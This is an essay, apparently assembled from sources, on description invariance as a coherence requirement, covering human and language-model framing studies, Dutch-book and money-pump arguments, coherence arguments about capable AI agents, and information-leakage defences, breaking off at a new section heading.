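# Description invariance as a coherence requirement for advanced AI agents

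## What description invariance asks of an agent

Description invariance is the principle that an agent's choices should not change when the same options are described in different but equivalent words. Decision theorists also call it extensionality. The best-known evidence that people break it comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that a disease threatened to kill 600 people in the United States and to choose between two programmes for fighting it.

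One group of 152 students chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose A. Another group of 155 read the same story with the programmes worded differently. Under C, 400 people would die. Under D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, even though it is the same programme as A, since 400 of the 600 die if 200 live. B and D are also the same programme.

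Each of these wordings is a frame, one of several equivalent ways of describing an option, outcome or event. A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by a change of frame. Its size is the framing gap, the difference in percentage points between how often people choose an option under one frame and under another. Here the gap is 50 points. Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of such people would choose the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

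### Stating the principle exactly

Classical choice theory treats a decision problem as a set of alternatives, from which a choice function picks one. But people always encounter the alternatives presented in some particular way. In *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures*, Oliva and Zahn (2018) give the example of a shopper looking for a hard drive who sees ten search results per page. Their model separates the problem from its representation, and the shopper's procedure works on the representation.

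The same separation yields a definition of description invariance. Let d and d∗ be two descriptions, let M(d) be the decision problem that d denotes, and let C(d) be the option that the agent chooses on meeting d. The agent is description-invariant when, for every such pair:

if M(d) = M(d∗), then C(d) = C(d∗).

C(d) is an option, not a label, so somebody who ticks "A" on one form and "C" on the other has made the same choice twice if both letters stand for the same option. Under description invariance, the text affects the choice only by determining which problem the agent faces. An observer who knew the problem and how this agent handles such problems could predict the choice without reading the text.

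What description invariance requires therefore depends largely on when two descriptions count as the same problem. For Tversky and Kahneman, a decision problem consists of the options, their possible outcomes and the probabilities that connect the two. By this definition, descriptions of the same problem can differ in more than wording such as "saved" and "die". In another of their experiments, people chose between a 25 percent chance of winning $30 and a 20 percent chance of winning $45, and 42 percent took the $30. Others faced a two-stage game with a 75 percent chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose what they would receive if they reached the second stage, either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45. Since a quarter of 80 percent is 20 percent, the two problems have identical outcomes and probabilities, yet 74 percent now took the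 $30. The experimenters picked one player in ten at random to play for real money. Neither version involves a loss, and they differ only in how the text divides up the chance events.

### Why the axioms of expected utility leave the gap open

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under risk. It says that a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to derive these utilities from preferences. If someone is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a utility scale with Amsterdam at the bottom and Cardiff at the top.

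John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's choices fit this rule whenever its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, which *VNM Theorem*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, lists in compact form:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. (Incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked.)
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. An agent that breaks this axiom is open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it with what it started with and less money.
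- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

These axioms apply to lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached, and not to the sentences that describe them. Write u(n) for the utility of n people surviving. Programmes A and C both have the expected utility u(200), and B and D both have ⅓·u(600) + ⅔·u(0). So whatever u is, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. No choice of u fits an agent that prefers A to B but D to C, because the theory treats A and C as one lottery and B and D as another before any axiom applies.

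Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, remark that invariance is so basic that theorists tacitly assume it when they characterise options, rather than stating it as an axiom to test. Faced with contrary evidence, theorists had been willing to give up independence, and some gave up transitivity, but they kept invariance. Even Bermúdez, who argues in *Against extensionality* that some frames ought to matter, begins by observing that invariance is almost the only thing decision theorists agree about.

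An agent can therefore satisfy all four axioms within every frame and still reverse its preference between frames. Suppose an agent values saving n lives at √n and losing m lives at −√m. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, A is worth √200, about 14.1, and B is worth ⅓·√600, about 8.2, so the agent picks A. When they are described as deaths, C is worth −√400, or −20, and D is worth −⅔·√600, about −16.3, so the agent picks D. Within each frame the agent maximises the expectation of one fixed function, so its preferences there are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. The two curves simplify Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation, prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and each further life or dollar counts for less. An experimenter who tested the four axioms thoroughly but used only one wording would find no violation.

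Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, turn the point into a formal result. Their agent chooses among strings of symbols, such as "if t then a, else b", where t is a statement about the world, rather than among lotteries. Their example is a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues on lung cancer treatment. Some respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Other respondents read the same figures as deaths. The share preferring radiation was 18 percent in the survival frame and 44 percent in the mortality frame.

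In the formal language of Blume and colleagues, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate statements, logically connected only if the agent's theory of the world connects them. An agent whose theory doesn't can favour surgery under one statement and radiation under the other without breaking any of their axioms, and still maximise expected utility. The states it considers include some in which 90 patients live and the number of deaths is not ten. If the missing equivalences are added to the agent's theory, the axioms no longer permit the reversal. On this account, the respondents' preferences were sound, but they lacked the arithmetic that links the two statements or were not in the habit of applying it.

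An agent could meet the requirement in at least two ways, according to Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper. It could recode every description into one standard form before evaluating anything, for instance by always counting survivors. Or it could value outcomes in strict proportion to their size and probability. People don't seem to do either reliably. An agent that did the second would value both disease programmes at 200 lives under either wording, without having to notice that the wordings are equivalent.

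### What the agent has to know

The definition so far suits an agent that always knows when two descriptions refer to the same thing. In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) starts with a perfectly rational, omniscient agent and adapts the principle in steps to agents that know less.

Fisher's initial version requires an agent to evaluate an object the same way under every description. "Cicero" and "Tully" are two names for one Roman orator, so an agent that knows everything cannot rate Cicero's oratory above Tully's. But a history student who doesn't know that they are the same man might admire Cicero's speeches against Catiline, think little of some legal defences by Tully, and so rate Cicero higher. The student seems ignorant rather than incoherent, so the next version exempts an agent that does not know that the descriptions refer to the same object.

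That exemption is too generous. Suppose a customer tries on several dresses, the last of them yellow and, unknown to her, made by Givenchy. The shop assistant then asks how the last one fitted. If the customer gives a better rating when the assistant calls it "the Givenchy one" than when the assistant calls it "the yellow one", her ignorance doesn't justify the difference, because she has already worn the dress and learns nothing more about its fit from the brand. Fisher's third version therefore adds a condition that the student meets but the customer does not. To be exempt, the agent must also think it possible that the descriptions refer to different things with different properties, and those properties must be of a kind that would justify different evaluations.

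On the usual reading, the people in the disease experiment are in the customer's position. Fisher thinks this verdict is premature, because it depends on how the participants understood the numbers. Suppose a basketball player made 40 percent of his shots and missed 60 percent. People rate him more highly when they hear the first figure than when they hear the second. If they take "made 40 percent" to mean at least 40, and "missed 60 percent" to mean at least 60, they are right to do so, since the first description allows for a better player. In the same way, if "200 saved" means at least 200 and "400 will die" means at least 400, the first is better news.

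Tversky and Kahneman could have replied with what Fisher calls the reflection test. If a decision maker would on reflection regard two descriptions as the same problem, they should make the same choice under both "even without the benefit of such reflection". By this test, someone who took the 40 percent as a minimum still violates the principle if they would agree, on seeing both sentences, that the two report the same performance. Fisher cites several studies in which people mostly stop giving different answers once they have considered both frames.

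Fisher objects that comparing two sentences is a different task from judging what one of them describes. A reader may naturally take the figure in a single sentence as a minimum, and may just as naturally take the figures as exact when both sentences appear together, because that would explain why they were set side by side. The later interpretation doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong. People may not notice the shift, so they may call their own answers inconsistent even though each was reasonable at the time. The fourth version of the principle therefore refers to descriptions as the agent interprets them in the context of evaluation.

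Fisher calls the proposal speculative and acknowledges experiments in which "at least" readings do not explain all of the framing effect. But the reflection test is also uncertain, because people who reflect do not always reach the conclusion its proponents expect. When Tversky and Kahneman showed both disease problems to the same people, many wanted to stay cautious in one and gamble in the other, though they also wanted to be consistent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report newer findings that participants often see nothing unreasonable in answering two frames differently, and that arguments for and against invariance hardly change their minds. If the decision maker is the judge, these participants' answers count as reasonable.

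Fisher's fifth version extends the exemption to agents that think the surrounding context differs. A speaker who says "made" rather than "missed" may be hinting that 40 percent is good by the league's standards. This is an example of information leakage, in which a listener can infer something from a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions. Fisher admits that a gap remains, because an agent may believe everything that implies the equivalence without having drawn the conclusion, and this is not obviously irrational. The disease problem exposes a violation under the strict definition, but whether it does under Fisher's fifth version cannot be determined without knowing what the respondents took the sentences to mean.

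### Why the question arises for language models

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train it further to follow instructions, suit human preferences or reason through mathematics. An AI agent, in current usage, is such a model given tools and a plan of several steps to carry out. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, point out that nobody explicitly designs these models to maximise expected payoff, and that their ability to choose well emerges from a mixture of training methods. Two differently worded sentences with the same meaning are different inputs to the model, and learning to predict text does not guarantee that they lead to the same action.

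Language models sometimes choose differently when a problem is reworded in a logically equivalent way. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of 82 models on a voting problem that set the voter's own interest against the group's. Each model answered two logically equivalent versions 20 times. The models chose one of the two options in 4.3 percent of answers to the version that stressed individual risk, and in 68.8 percent of answers to the version that stressed cooperation. A reader of Fisher might ask whether the models took the wording as a hint about how others would vote.

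### Framing, noise, order and new information

A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a different answer to a reworded prompt proves little by itself. Description invariance therefore requires such an agent to choose each option with the same probability under d as under d∗. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, measured how much answers varied between runs and between wordings. They asked models for advice on medical, financial, legal and career decisions, giving either the chance of a good outcome (the gain frame) or the matching chance of not getting it (the loss frame). In one part of the study, three models answered every prompt three times. Two answers to the same frame disagreed in 7.12 percent of comparisons, while answers to different frames disagreed in 34.32 percent. If the frame had made no difference,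 the two rates would have been about equal, because every comparison would have been between draws from the same distribution. The frame therefore accounts for about 27 percentage points of the disagreement.

In the main test, with seven models, the recommendation changed between frames in 32.4 percent of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63 percent. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". Wording seems to affect whether a model commits itself much more than which side it takes.

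By the strict definition, a reshuffled menu is another representation of the same problem, so a fully invariant agent ignores the order of the options too. The effects of order and meaning still need to be tested separately, because an experimenter who changes both at once cannot tell which one changed the choice. Order can also be informative. Oliva and Zahn note that a shopper who cares only about price does well to take the first item on a list sorted by price. Ge and colleagues put each question to a model ten times and separately score its consistency across orders, across requests for different kinds of explanation, and across gain and loss frames. Their frame score compares how often a model picks an option under gains with how often it rejects that option under losses. This comparison suits lotteries whose payoffs have changed sign better than it suits two descriptions of one lottery,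 so the score may not measure description invariance in the strict sense.

An agent that changes its choice because it has learned something new does not violate description invariance. Studies that change the wording and add information at the same time cannot separate the two effects. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, varied them separately by letting models read cards with further facts about the options. With no cards, the share choosing the safe option was between 27 and 79 points lower under loss wording than under gain wording, depending on the model. With two cards, the gap was smaller in all six models. Chandramouli and Gernand warn that the cards also changed the format of the prompt, and that most of the facts on them counted against the risky option. Such facts could push a model towards the safe choice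 under both wordings, which would narrow the gap without making the model less sensitive to wording.

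## The case that capable agents will become invariant

The wording of options still affects which ones language models choose, but some theorists expect this to stop as AI agents become more capable. Their main reason is that a trader could take money from an agent swayed by wording just by choosing how to describe the trades. An agent that noticed this would try to fix it, and so would its developers.

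### Ramsey's link between wording and sure loss

The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey measured degrees of belief by the options people prefer, such as the bets they would take, and argued that consistent degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Anyone whose beliefs broke those laws would also break basic laws of preference, such as transitivity. Ramsey concluded that such a person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he thought absurd, and that a cunning bettor could arrange bets that made the person lose money whatever happened.

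Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, as Vineberg (2016) points out in *Dutch Book Arguments*, and philosophers have disagreed about what he meant it to show. The guaranteed loss may be what makes the beliefs irrational, or it may only reveal an existing fault, which is that the person puts two prices on one thing. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, leans towards the second reading, treating the gambling as a dramatic device and looking for the logic underneath.

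*Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the example of an agent whose degrees of belief in a statement and its negation are both 0.51, so they add up to more than one. The agent will pay $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Together the bets cost $1.02 and return exactly $1, so the agent loses $0.02 whether or not the statement is true.

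Skyrms defines a betting arrangement as a function from possible states of affairs to payoffs. The pair of bets is therefore the same arrangement as a plain dollar, because both yield $1 in every state. Yet the agent values it at $1.02 when a bookmaker presents it as two bets and at $1 when someone offers it as a dollar. This two-cent difference comes from the dependence on form that Ramsey had in mind. For this argument, Skyrms assumes that only the payoffs matter to the agent, and that each extra ounce of gold is worth as much to it after large winnings as after large losses.

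Ramsey argued that incoherent beliefs make an agent's choices depend on the form in which its options are presented. The case for description invariance needs the reverse argument, that an agent whose choices depend on form is exposed to a sure loss. Titiev's *Diagnosis of Ailing Belief Systems* (1993) set out to clarify this connection. It starts from the observation that the prices people consider fair for bets can vary with how the contingencies are described, even when every description is correct. Two simple cases, one involving preferences and the other beliefs, show how the loss comes about.

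### Paying to switch and switch back

Suppose a dealer has set aside $100, and an agent holds one of two tickets. The sure ticket gives the agent $40. The gamble gives it a 40 percent chance of the whole $100 and otherwise nothing. In the gain frame, the agent either keeps $40 for certain or has a 40 percent chance of keeping everything. In the loss frame, it either loses $60 for certain or has a 60 percent chance of losing everything.

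Suppose the agent values money the way the agent in the disease example valued lives, so that keeping $n is worth √n and losing $m is worth −√m. In the gain frame, the sure ticket is worth √40 ≈ 6.3 and the gamble is worth 0.4·√100 = 4. In the loss frame, the sure ticket is worth −√60 ≈ −7.7 and the gamble is worth −0.6·√100 = −6. The agent therefore prefers the sure ticket in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame, and in each frame it will pay $1 to get the ticket it prefers.

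The agent starts with the gamble. The dealer describes both tickets in the gain frame and offers to swap the gamble for the sure ticket for a $1 fee, and the agent accepts. The dealer then describes the same two tickets in the loss frame and offers the gamble back for another $1, and the agent accepts again. It now has the gamble it started with and $2 less. If it judges each offer afresh, the dealer can run 50 rounds and collect $100, the most either ticket could pay.

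Everything the dealer says is true. The fee could also be much higher. If the agent counts the fee as a smaller gain in one frame and a larger loss in the other, it would pay almost $24 to leave the gamble and about $12 to return to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, tells a similar story about a violation of the independence axiom in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. But most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million, although this is the same choice preceded by a coin toss that might cancel the game. Before the toss, someone with both preferences pays a penny to move a switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million option. If the coin allows the game to go ahead, they pay another penny to move it back.

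Between paying the first penny and the second, this person learns how the coin landed, which changes the odds. The agent with the tickets makes its second payment after only the dealer's wording has changed, without learning anything new, so that payment is harder to justify.

### Two prices for one event

A dealer can exploit beliefs in the same way. Suppose two teams are about to play a basketball final, which cannot end in a draw. An agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to "the home team will win" and 0.5 to "the visitors will lose". It will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, at a price in dollars equal to the probability it assigns to the event. The dealer sells the agent a ticket on the home team winning for $0.60 and buys one from it on the visitors losing for $0.50. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses $0.10 whichever team wins.

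| The agent's bet | Home team wins | Visitors win |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on "the home team will win" for $0.60 | gains $0.40 | loses $0.60 |
| Sells a ticket on "the visitors will lose" for $0.50 | loses $0.50 | gains $0.50 |
| Total | loses $0.10 | loses $0.10 |

Within any one frame, this agent can satisfy the laws of probability, just as it can satisfy the axioms of expected utility. For example, it can give the home team a 0.6 chance of winning and a 0.4 chance of not winning, and give the visitors a 0.5 chance of losing and a 0.5 chance of not losing, since each pair adds up to one.

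The agent loses money when the dealer combines the frames. Selling a ticket on "the visitors will lose" for $0.50 has the same payoffs as buying one on "the visitors will win" for $0.50. So the agent has in effect spent $1.10 on two tickets, one for each team, which together return $1. This is the same kind of Dutch book as in the encyclopedia's example, except that here the prices add up to more than $1 because the match is described in two ways.

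Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that no sensible trader buys and sells at the same price. A cautious agent might buy only at three cents below its estimate and sell only at three cents above. It would pay $0.57 and receive $0.53, losing four cents instead of ten. A margin of five cents on each side would eliminate the loss, but the agent would also miss many good trades.

### What a money pump proves

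The ticket example resembles the standard money pump, which exploits a cycle of preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates it with a job offer in 1955. The candidate has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the pay. The candidate prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the original full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the candidate holds the original contract and is $60 poorer.

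Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality as one showing that an otherwise rational agent who violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. The payment can be of any size. The exploiter may not rely on any information that the agent lacks, because losing money to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

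This condition defeats the simple version of the pump. A candidate who knows the dean's whole plan can work backwards from the last exchange, where they would pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the associate post therefore means ending up with the original contract and less money, so the candidate does better to stop at the assistant post.

Gustafsson therefore discusses a money pump in which the agent pays at the start. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20, leaving the candidate with the full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that too, a choice between the assistant post and the full professorship. The candidate can foresee that if they refuse the first offer, they will accept the associate post, because they prefer it to the assistant post, which they would choose at the end. Because they prefer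 the full professorship less $20 to the associate post, they pay, although they could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer.

Foresight also protects the agent with the tickets at first. If it knows that the dealer will change the wording, it refuses to exchange the gamble, because it would only end up with the gamble again and be $2 poorer. But the dealer can charge this agent at the start too. The dealer gives it the sure ticket and tells it, in the gain frame, that tomorrow somebody will offer it the gamble for $1 in the loss frame. The agent predicts that it will accept. Today it prefers the sure ticket, so it pays $1 to cancel tomorrow's offer, even though it could keep the ticket for free by refusing the offer tomorrow.

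The two pumps still prove different things. The candidate's preferences stay the same, and no ranking of the three contracts fits them. Gustafsson holds preferences fixed because the pump is meant to test their structure, and revising them does not seem irrational. The agent with the tickets has only two options and ranks them sensibly in either frame. If its preferences change whenever the wording does, its payments resemble those of someone whose tastes change, and Gustafsson's argument does not apply directly.

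The alternative is to say that the agent's preferences are fixed but cover four items, because each ticket comes in two wordings. It prefers the sure ticket to the gamble when both appear as gains, and the gamble to the sure ticket when both appear as losses. These two preferences do not form a cycle on their own. They form one if the agent is also indifferent between the two wordings of each ticket:

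sure (gain) ≻ gamble (gain) ~ gamble (loss) ≻ sure (loss) ~ sure (gain)

Here ≻ means "preferred to" and ~ means "exactly as good as". Description invariance would lead us to expect the two indifferences, so the pump cannot establish the principle without first assuming them.

Gustafsson considers a similar way to avoid the charge of irrationality in the standard money pump, which is to count a contract that the candidate could have kept for free as a different outcome from the same contract in other circumstances. He replies that if people could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, no sequence of choices would count as irrational. He proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A defender of invariance can apply this rule to the tickets. The agent will end up with the same money under either wording, so if money is all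 it cares about here, it has no reason to prefer one wording to the other.

### Why the weakness would not last

Showing that an agent could lose money does not show that future agents will lack the weakness. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to think they will lack it in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). He argued that systems able to improve themselves converge on the kind of rational agent that von Neumann described in his work on economics. He set out the reasoning in a short lecture in 2008, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

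In the lecture, Omohundro says that a system is exploited when it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and fuel driving in circles even if nobody is trying to cheat them. Adversaries make these losses worse because they profit from finding such weaknesses. Markets therefore push traders towards rational behaviour, and natural selection does the same for animals.

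In Omohundro's view, both pressures remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI system that can examine and change its own design could also look for weaknesses that nobody has discovered yet, and would have a reason to remove them all if doing so didn't take too many resources. A change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards, so even a small improvement may be worth a lot of effort. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) disputes the premise that AI systems would want to change themselves in this way.

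In the case of framing, the agent with the tickets would review its trades and find that it had paid $2 a round to stay where it was. It could then decide always to prefer the sure ticket or always to prefer the gamble, since either rule would have saved the money. Yudkowsky makes the same point about somebody with a cycle of preferences among three pizza toppings. There are at least six consistent ways to rank the toppings, and any of them would end the losses. The argument therefore implies that the agent will become consistent, but not which preference it will settle on.

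Invariance could come from an agent's developers as well as from self-modification. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Each interception takes two missiles costing $50,000 apiece, while many incoming rockets cost a few hundred dollars and will land in empty fields. The control system has to weigh the expected harm from each rocket against the cost of stopping it. Since inconsistent decisions could lead to deaths, Omohundro expects the designers to want a system whose choices fit a single utility function.

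Suppose a framing effect made such a system intercept a rocket when its radar software reported a 10 percent chance of a hit, but not when it reported a 90 percent chance of a miss. The system would either spend $100,000 on rockets it should have ignored or leave people unprotected from rockets it should have stopped. An engineer who found the fault would fix it without needing a theory of rationality. Omohundro accepts that perfectly rational action takes too much computation in most environments, so he expects only the best approximation that a system's resources allow.

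The loss does not require an opponent, either. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants to save as many lives as possible. If no single price per life fits the administrator's decisions, moving money between projects would save more lives. Framing can cause this waste. An administrator who will spend up to $1 million to "prevent a death" but only $500,000 to "save a life" would approve a $900,000 project that prevents one death and reject a $600,000 project that saves one life. Swapping the projects would save as many people and leave $300,000 for other patients.

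Yudkowsky states the general argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI. An agent that is wasting money may notice and change its behaviour, or its programmers may notice and change it. Training may also remove the behaviour without anyone noticing, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns more reward, and behaviour that wastes money earns less. None of this requires the agent or its makers to know of Ramsey's work, only that particular losses show up as problems.

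Yudkowsky predicts that people will not be able to foresee any large inconsistency in a sufficiently optimised agent. If an inconsistency is simple enough for people to foresee, the agent can find and remove it, and if it is large enough to be worth our attention, removing it is worth the agent's effort. He does not predict perfect coherence, because an agent with limited computing power may still rate a theorem as less likely than the theorem together with a lemma when mention of the lemma suggests a proof.

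Well-known framing effects fit this description closely. Anyone who has read Tversky and Kahneman can write two versions of the disease problem and predict which way the answers will shift. On Yudkowsky's view, an advanced agent should therefore lose this sensitivity to framing early, even if it still makes mistakes about equivalences that take a long proof to establish.

Yudkowsky also names some ways the prediction could fail. Training might produce a highly capable agent but fail to remove one particular inconsistency. An inconsistency might do the agent no harm, so that removing it would not be worth even a little computing power. Or developers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware, and then prevent it from modifying itself. He therefore advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out not to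 be coherent in the expected way.

### Accuracy as a separate pressure

Another argument for invariance rests on accuracy rather than exploitation. Whether the home team wins does not depend on how anyone describes the match, so a process that is good at finding the truth will tend to give the same answer under every description. If rewording the question changes the answer without adding evidence, something other than the facts has influenced it. Similarly, the laws of physics are the same in all coordinates, so physicists can choose whichever make a calculation easiest.

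Inconsistency worsens the score of the basketball forecasts. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the home team wins, the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.16 and 0.25, an average of 0.205. A forecast of 0.55 under both descriptions would have scored 0.2025. If the home team loses, the averages are 0.305 and 0.3025. The consistent forecaster does better by 0.0025 in either case.

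The improvement is small but certain, and it does not require a bettor. Training that rewarded accuracy under both descriptions would favour forecasts that agree. However, this pressure affects choices only by changing beliefs. The agent with the tickets may know under either description that the sure ticket leaves it with $40, so its forecasts could be flawless while it kept paying the dealer.

### What the argument assumes

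The conclusion that capable agents will become description-invariant depends on the following premises.

1. The agent has preferences that its own choices can frustrate. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes this a condition of all such arguments, since a system without preferences of this kind has nothing to lose by its own lights.
2. The two descriptions present the same options. The wording tells the agent nothing new, and the agent has no good reason to care about the wording for its own sake.
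3. The agent is in a position to recognise that the descriptions are equivalent, and recognising it costs less than the losses it would prevent.
4. The agent's preference in each frame is strong enough that it will give something up to act on it, whether money, time or another resource, and it values that resource in both frames.
5. The agent meets the same options in different frames often enough to lose something that matters, or it can foresee such losses and has reason to prevent them.
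6. The agent has no cheaper protection that would leave its sensitivity to wording in place, such as remembering its last trade or refusing to deal with strangers.
7. The agent, its developers, its competitors or its training process can detect the losses, and at least one of them has both the means and the motive to act on them.
8. The correction is general. It removes the sensitivity to wording itself, where a narrower repair would cover only the frames that have already caused a loss.
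9. No other pressure of similar strength favours agents that respond to wording.

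## The case that rational agents may respond to wording

The argument from exploitation assumes that an agent learns nothing from the wording of an offer and that it ranks the options it faces. Psychologists, philosophers and game theorists have questioned both assumptions and together offered five defences of agents whose choices vary with wording. Each defence applies to only some framing effects.

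### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

People rarely choose between equivalent descriptions at random. They are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was recently full than if it was recently empty, so a listener can infer something about the cup's past. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie tested whether listeners do this without being told to. They gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup and then place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Both cups then held the same amount, but participants asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full.

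In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Logically equivalent frames may not be information equivalent. If 30 of a research team's 50 projects succeeded, then 20 did not, and either figure gives the whole record. But when Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe such a record to a manager, those who had read that the team was impressive mentioned successes more often. A manager who gives the team a bigger budget after hearing about its successes is responding to evidence of what the speaker thinks of the team.

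An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how such evidence can reverse a choice. A manager hears about the basketball player who made 40 percent of his shots and missed 60 percent, but doesn't know whether 40 percent is good for the league, and gives that a probability of one half. Suppose speakers say "made 40 percent" 80 percent of the time if the figure is good and 40 percent of the time if it is poor. Otherwise they say "missed 60 percent". Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence, then gives:

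P(good | "made") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 2/3

P(good | "missed") = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1/4

Suppose the player is worth $3 million to the team if 40 percent is good and $1 million if it is poor. His expected value is then about $2.33 million after "made" and $1.5 million after "missed". At a price of $2 million, the manager should sign him only after "made", and would do worse on average by ignoring the wording.

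The same calculation shows that the wording should not matter if a coin toss decided which sentence the speaker used, because both probabilities would stay at one half. Nor should it matter to a manager who already knew the league average. McKenzie and colleagues describe two relevant experiments from 2017. In the first, some participants rated the player after reading one of the two sentences, and others used the sentence to estimate how a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates for the typical player. A third group then saw the player's full record, both made and missed, together with one of these estimates. They valued him more highly if the estimate came from somebody who had read "made", so the inference alone was enough to reproduce the effect in people who had never seen the one-sided sentence.

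In the second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player. The same people responded as strongly as everyone else to whether a medical treatment was described with survival or mortality figures, so they were not immune to framing in general.

An agent that treats wording as evidence should also consider who is speaking. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people and varied whether the speaker and the listener were collaborating or competing. Competition consistently reduced the framing effect. Limiting the speaker's apparent freedom to choose a frame, which should have made the frame less informative, reduced the effect only occasionally. So people adjust to how far they can trust a speaker, but they seem to keep responding to some wordings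 that they have little reason to treat as evidence.

Leakage therefore justifies responding to wording only if the speaker had a choice of words and that choice gives information about the option's value. The disease problem doesn't clearly meet this condition. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, the experimenter describes either both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. A hint that applied equally to both programmes would give no reason to switch between them, and nobody has established that speakers use "saved" in circumstances that favour the certain programme over the gamble. The agent that paid to exchange its tickets has even less justification, since it knew every payoff and probability and was listening to a dealer who profited from each trade.

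### Numbers that set a minimum

The two wordings may also give a reader different information. On the reading that Fisher discusses, "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be. Suppose, again only for illustration, that someone reads it this way and considers every number of survivors from 200 to 600 equally likely. They would expect the certain programme to save 400 people. If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die", and consider every number of survivors from 0 to 200 equally likely, they would expect the programme to save 100. The gamble saves 200 on average under either wording, so someone who wanted to save as many people as possible would choose the certain programme in the first case and the gamble in the second.

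In 1995, Anton Kühberger found evidence that fits this account. The framing effect disappeared when he completed the description of the certain option to read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". The longer sentence rules out reading "200" as "at least 200". But it also mentions the deaths, which removes the one-sided emphasis on survivors, so the result can't show which change mattered.

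McKenzie and colleagues doubt that reading figures as minimums explains much of risky choice, because framing effects also occur with monetary gambles, where that reading is implausible. Few people who hear that a ticket pays $40 will suppose that it might pay more. An agent that reads the figures as minimums doesn't violate invariance as Fisher states it, but this defence isn't available if the agent knows the figures are exact.

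### When neither option is better

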